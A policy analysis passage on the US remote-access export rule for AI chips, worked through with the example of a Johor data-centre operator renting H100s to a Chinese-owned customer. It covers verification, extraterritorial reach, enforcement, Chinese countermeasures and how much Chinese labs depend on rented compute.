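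Ordinary business facts may be more helpful. If the site has 2 million visits a day and shows ten product lists per visit, it needs about 230 lists a second. Spread over 1,000 chips, that is about one list per chip every four seconds. An H100 could perform about 4,000 trillion operations in that time. The customer may have a good explanation, such as frequent retraining, but the operator has reason to ask for it.

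An operator that rents out whole machines can't currently prove that they run only recommenders. It could come much closer by running the recommender as a managed service. The operator would install software that an independent auditor had examined, and the customer would supply data but could not load its own programs. Remote attestation could then show that the audited software was running. Many customers would refuse because their recommender is one of their most valuable secrets, though some might show it to an auditor who promised not to share it with the operator.

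### Contracts, audits and technical checks

Contract terms are much cheaper than any of these measures. The Johor operator can require the customer to declare its uses, keep recommender systems on separate machines, report changes and admit an auditor at short notice. These terms don't stop a customer from lying, but they give the operator grounds to end the contract. For H200 sales to China, BIS likewise relies on the buyer's customer checks and a list of remote users.

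An audit provides stronger evidence than meters do because the auditor can inspect code, job logs and the staff's explanations together. But a customer can hide evidence before an audit and easily alter logs on machines it controls. Meters run continuously, and the customer can't edit the operator's records of electricity and traffic, but an unusual reading usually has several possible explanations. It therefore makes sense to use meters to decide when to send an auditor. For example, if a shop's servers use as much power at four in the morning as during an evening sale, an auditor should check what they are running.

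Section 744.24 depends on what the operator knows, so the operator does not have to be certain that a use is allowed. A specific contract, a plausible number of chips and explanations for any odd readings would be good evidence that the operator had no reason to suspect a forbidden use. A one-line promise of "recommendation workloads" for 36,000 chips would be weak evidence.

Operators with existing customers have to judge this soon. If the Johor operator has supplied more than the threshold to a Chinese-owned customer since before the rule, it has until February 17, 2027 to get a license or be confident that the exemption applies. Morrison Foerster says the interaction between that deadline and the exemption needs separate analysis. An operator that has only the customer's word would be wise to apply for a license.

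## Reach over foreign operators, enforcement and side effects

The Johor operator is a Malaysian company with a data center in Malaysia, and its chips came from a factory in Taiwan. If it signs up a Chinese-owned customer for 1,000 H100s without a license, it probably breaks no Malaysian law. The United States claims authority over the deal anyway, because the chips are products of American technology.

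### The foreign direct product rule

The EAR's foreign direct product rules apply American export controls to items made abroad that are the direct product of certain American technology or software (Faegre Drinker, 2024). They also cover items made in a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product.

For AI chips, the item must be a controlled chip or computer that is a direct product in this sense, and it must be going to a place that the rule covers. Nvidia designed the H100 with American software, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it with machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the second condition to the whole world, so every destination now meets it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this extension when it rescinded most of that rule. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Johor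 is therefore subject to the EAR, as it would be if shipped from Texas.

The operator's existing chips are a harder case. In 2024 the rule covered chips going to countries for which a license was already required, and to companies with parents in D:5 countries or Macau. A Malaysian-owned operator in Johor was in neither group, so H100s shipped to it directly from Taiwan that year may have been outside the EAR when they arrived. On the natural reading of the worldwide rule, the EAR cover them now. The operator could fairly object that it bought the chips free of American jurisdiction and that BIS acquired its authority afterwards. It could not make that objection if the servers had come from a factory in California.

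The rule can also apply to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate the EAR, because Huawei had probably obtained or produced them with American technology and without a license. An operator that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's might therefore still be subject to American law.

Other countries have long disputed this kind of authority. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and France ordered a company operating there to deliver the equipment. Reagan lifted the ban within five months. Malaysia, by contrast, has so far told its data centers to comply with the American chip rules.

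### Refusing the next order

BIS can stop the operator's next chip delivery, though it cannot send officers into Johor to switch off servers. At $2 per chip-hour, the operator earns about $4.4 million a year from the roughly 250 H100s that put its Chinese-owned customer over the threshold. Access to newer chips is worth much more than that. At the prices in Speedmatrix's records, a GB300 costs about $45,000 and is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so one H100's worth of computing power costs about $18,000, compared with $30,000 for an actual H100. A competitor with the newer chips could charge considerably less.

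The threat depends on Nvidia and the server makers, which have staff and assets in the United States and would face penalties for supplying a forbidden customer. A secondhand dealer in a third country has less to lose from those penalties.

### Fines, denial orders and blacklists

BIS and the Justice Department have several ways to punish an operator:

| Sanction | What it involves | Effect on the Johor operator |
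|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | About $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more | Hard to collect without American assets |
| Criminal charges | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation | Managers could face arrest when they travel |
| Denial order | A ban on taking part in transactions involving items subject to the EAR | No new chips, spare parts or controlled software |
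| Entity List | A license requirement, often with a presumption of denial | Similar, and BIS need not prove a violation |

A fine can be up to twice the value of the transaction, so its size could depend on what counts as the transaction. A year's rent for 1,000 H100s is about $17.5 million, so the limit would be $35 million. But BIS treats the arrival of a new customer as a transfer of the chips themselves, even though they are only rented. The chips cost about $30 million, so on that view the limit is $60 million.

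In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for supplying more than 7 million hard drives to Huawei in violation of a foreign direct product rule. BIS could expect to collect because Seagate had large American operations. Criminal charges against a foreign operator's managers would face a different obstacle, because extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

Cutting off supplies can hurt a company much faster. After BIS issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, in April 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within a month. President Trump then intervened, and ZTE settled for a $1 billion fine and another $400 million held in reserve. The episode is good evidence that a denial order can cripple a company that depends on American parts, and that a president may give up such an order in a deal.

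BIS does not appear to have publicly fined any data center operator for renting chips to a Chinese company. Such rentals were mostly lawful before November 2026. The main action against a cloud operator so far came when BIS added Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the Entity List because of the risk of diversion. Prosecutors have concentrated on people who sell or move hardware. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), for instance, covers an American case against Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion worth of chips. Nobody yet knows how BIS would prove that an operator knew its customer had a hidden parent in Shanghai.

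### How many people BIS has

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million. That would buy 73 racks of GB300s at $3.2 million each, fewer than a third of the 249 in Speedmatrix's July 2025 order. The budget also has to cover licensing and enforcement for every other controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2025 a single officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. If that officer managed two site visits a week for 50 weeks, the region would get 100 visits a year, covering all kinds of goods.

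Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the Government Accountability Office found BIS already stretched by hardware exports alone. Tan expects cloud providers to do most of the checking themselves. That seems right, so BIS will depend heavily on tips, journalists and license applications to find the operators that don't check.

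### Malaysian and Singaporean controls

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, transship or send in transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse an item that isn't on Malaysia's own control list. "American origin" presumably includes chips that American companies design and have made in Taiwan, since otherwise the permit requirement wouldn't cover most American-designed AI chips.

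The Johor operator now needs permission from Malaysia as well as the United States to send servers to China. It can rent the same servers to a company in Shanghai without a Malaysian permit, because the servers stay in Malaysia.

Trade statistics suggest why Malaysia acted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion gap were all AI servers, it would correspond to more than 100,000 H100-class chips at $30,000 each. Trading partners' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a port. But a gap this large needs an explanation, and a permit requirement alone won't close it, because smugglers can declare servers as something else.

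Under its own law, Singapore controls listed strategic goods, including those in transit, and punishes false customs declarations. It does not enforce the American chip controls as such, so its server cases are about fraud.

Singapore's customs officers also see only a small part of the business done there. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but products shipped there brought in less than 2 percent. A company can sign a contract in Singapore for servers that go straight from Taiwan to Johor, so the servers never pass through Singapore's customs.

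### Europe and Japan

The European Union's export control regulation treats sending software or technology abroad electronically, or making it available to people abroad, as an export. The regulation does not mention renting out computing power. The EU added some advanced computing chips to its control list in November 2025, so shipping them out of Europe can require a European license. A data center in Frankfurt that rents the same chips to a Shanghai company probably does not need a license, unless it also supplies controlled software or knows the chips will be used for weapons purposes.

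Since 1996 the EU has had a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. The statute does not cover the American chip rules, so a European operator can follow them without breaking it.

Japan's main export control law likewise covers goods and transfers of technology, so Datasection's rental to Tencent apparently needed no Japanese license. Tan puts that deal at $1.2 billion for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. At 36,000 TPP each, the chips total 540 million TPP, 45 times the American threshold. Datasection may now need permission from Washington to continue a contract that Japan allows.

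Neither the EU nor Japan appears to have adopted a requirement like section 744.24. As long as the best chips depend on American technology, the United States can regulate large rentals in both places by itself. If a European or Japanese company made a competitive chip without that technology, the United States would need those governments to adopt similar rules.

### The warning to host countries

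In the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It lists several possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign people and companies involved

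Lowering a country's status could affect many products besides AI chips, because the country groups also determine which license exceptions exporters can use. Import restrictions would probably need a different legal basis, since the Export Control Reform Act mainly covers exports. Restricting imports from Malaysia could also be awkward for the United States, because Malaysia does about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing, and American companies depend on some of the goods that would be restricted.

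It is unclear what a country must do to avoid "tolerating" evasion. Malaysia could enforce its permit requirement strictly and still let operators rent to Chinese companies, since Malaysian law does not forbid it. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries in its new license requirement for chip shipments. If BIS published such evidence, those governments would also know what to fix.

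### China's countermeasures

China condemned the rule on November 17, the day after BIS released it. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson also called it "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for laws a country applies outside its territory. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the ministry did not say which ones. The rule took effect two days later.

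China can already punish companies for complying with foreign controls. Under Decree 835, it can put foreign companies and individuals that follow "unjustified" foreign rules on a "Malicious Entities List". China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) adds that the decree permits lawsuits against them and may cover conduct outside China.

Three US government bodies warned on November 30 about this decree and five others. The possible penalties include asset seizures and travel bans, and they can fall on a company's executives and their families (Stan, 2026, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*). China's commerce ministry said the warning smeared Chinese law (闫, 2026, *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes US business advisory on China*).

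China had used Decree 835 twice by then. In May and August 2026, its justice ministry barred people from helping the EU investigate Nuctech, a security equipment company, and JD.com, an online retailer. Neither case concerned chips, but after BIS's May 2025 warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry had already said that anyone who helped carry out the warning might be violating Chinese law.

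If the Johor operator cuts its customer from 1,000 H100s to 750 because of the American rule, the customer's parent in Shanghai could sue the operator in China for the lost computing power. An operator with no Chinese assets, staff or suppliers might ignore a Chinese judgment, but data centers often buy transformers, cooling equipment and optical parts from China. An American cloud company with a business in Shanghai is in a worse position, because the United States can penalize it for continuing the rental and China can penalize it for ending the rental.

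Either company could reduce the risk by refusing the extra chips for an ordinary commercial reason, such as a lack of capacity. Many companies in the same position probably will, which would make the effect of the American rule harder to see.

China's strongest response may be to restrict exports of rare earths. Tan recalls that it did so in 2025 when the United States extended its blacklists to majority-owned subsidiaries, though American tariffs also played a part. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, by Tan's figures, and the American defense industry needs them. The truce that followed is due to end in January 2027, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). If it lapses, it will be nearly impossible to separate the harm caused by the remote access rule from the harm caused by the wider trade dispute.

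### Do Chinese labs depend on rented chips?

Supporters of legal duties on operators say such duties will slow Chinese AI development with acceptable side effects. Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the House bill on remote access, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. The argument holds only if Chinese labs depend on rented chips, cannot replace them, and would lose more from the duties than the United States would.

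In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. For the upper figure, King starts with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those in China, those at companies that don't rent them out, and those that American labs use. The remainder is what Chinese companies could rent if no other customers competed for it.

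A simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gave about 1 million, which would add at least 80 percent to the computing power China has without rentals. In that case rentals would be

0.8 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 44 percent

of the total. Another approach gives a smaller share. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If that includes rented chips, King's 670,000 would be 24 percent. This is close to an Institute for Progress estimate that overseas data centers supply 25 percent of China's computing power for AI research in 2026, as reported in AiSeek's *US issues China-risk warning to companies with business interests there* (2026). These estimates partly rely on the same news reports, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. BIS published no figure of its own, according to EconoTimes'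 *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

Dependence on overseas rentals also varies among companies. Tan finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, by contrast, found startups renting from clouds inside China and building their own data centers. There is fairly good evidence that overseas rentals matter a great deal to a few leading companies, but much weaker evidence on how much they matter to the industry as a whole.

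### Huawei chips and licensed imports

Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier to Nvidia, but Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

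A small share of Nvidia's output could still be a lot of chips. If Nvidia made 15 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 4 percent would be 600,000, almost as many as King's lower estimate of all Chinese rentals. But Chinese companies already use most of what Huawei makes, so to replace the rentals, Huawei would have to produce enough chips to match them on top of what those companies already use.

Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI concludes from the job postings that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the first and largest stage of training. One exception, GLM-Image, has 16 billion parameters and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest Chinese models.

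Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* gives more weight to such exceptions and argues that American controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production. They have, but China was already spending heavily on its chip industry years before the 2022 controls. In testimony to the House China committee, Kyle Chan described a Chinese strategy that relies less on the largest models and more on efficiency and wide adoption. A lab following that strategy would lose less from a chip shortage.

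Labs can also change how they use the chips they have. Suppose the Shanghai parent trains models on 1,000 rented H100s in Johor and answers users' questions with another 1,000 Nvidia chips at home. If it loses the Johor chips, it can use Huawei chips to answer questions and train on the Nvidia chips at home. The Huawei chips would then make up for the lost rental, even though they weren't used to train a large model.

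Licensed imports may be the easier replacement. King cites reports that licenses for Nvidia's H200 allow up to 75,000 chips per customer. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so nine customers buying the maximum would have the equivalent of 675,000 H100s, enough to replace all the rentals by King's lower estimate. American officials had approved more than 879,000 chips by May 2026, though not all had shipped. According to Tan, Beijing has reacted coolly to the offer and pushed companies toward domestic chips. So China could make up much of the loss with American chips if both governments let it, but Beijing's own policy may be partly keeping them out.

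If computing power doubles every year, losing a share *s* of it causes a delay of

log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) years.

Losing every rental would set China back by about five months if rentals are 24 percent of the total, or ten months if they are 44 percent. If half the rentals continue, under licenses or in American data centers, the delay would be two to four months. These figures are based on the assumption that all computing power is equally useful. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* points out that a company that can't find enough chips in one place may have to train a smaller model or run fewer experiments. The leading labs could therefore lose more than the average.

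There are already signs of a shortage. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026) links to a report in which Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said that Chinese companies were delaying models and slowing their cloud expansion for lack of advanced chips. She said this eight days after the remote access rule took effect, which is too soon to separate the rule's effect from those of the older controls and the Megaspeed scandal.

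### What American companies could lose

At $18,000 each, 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion to buy. That is 5 to 6 percent of Nvidia's roughly $216 billion in revenue in the year to January 2026, but operators bought the chips over several years, and server makers kept part of the money. As long as other customers are waiting for chips, Nvidia can also sell them what Chinese tenants no longer use.

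Cloud operators have more at stake. At $2 per chip-hour, the same rentals bring in up to $11.7 billion a year. Much, but not all, of that goes to companies in Southeast Asia and Japan. Tan reports that the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

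Nvidia's main argument is that, in the longer term, wide access to American chips keeps foreign developers using American technology. In a Hudson Institute memo, *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, Lee (2026) similarly warns that the United States could lose its influence over AI standards in the region if China builds better local partnerships. For now, Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export, so an operator in Johor that dislikes the American paperwork has little else to buy. The argument will become stronger if Huawei's production grows faster than Epoch AI expects.

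The commercial benefit of slowing Chinese competitors looks modest at present. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The case for the controls therefore depends mostly on military and intelligence risks, and nobody can put a dollar value on those to compare with lost sales. If China cut off magnet exports, it could easily cost American manufacturers more than the lost rentals, but China would be taking a risk too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States.

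The United States may also lose information if Chinese labs stop renting from US cloud providers. American intelligence agencies can legally collect data about foreigners abroad from those providers, which may reveal what the labs are building. Tan leaves open how valuable this information is. If section 744.24 drives Chinese customers from Johor to Texas, American agencies could learn more about them, but the rule would do less to slow their work.

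Tan also describes the opposing view that Washington can use cloud controls only once and should save them for a more dangerous moment. That would be a good objection to a total ban, but with case-by-case licenses and an adjustable threshold, BIS can tighten or loosen access later, as long as Chinese companies still want the chips.
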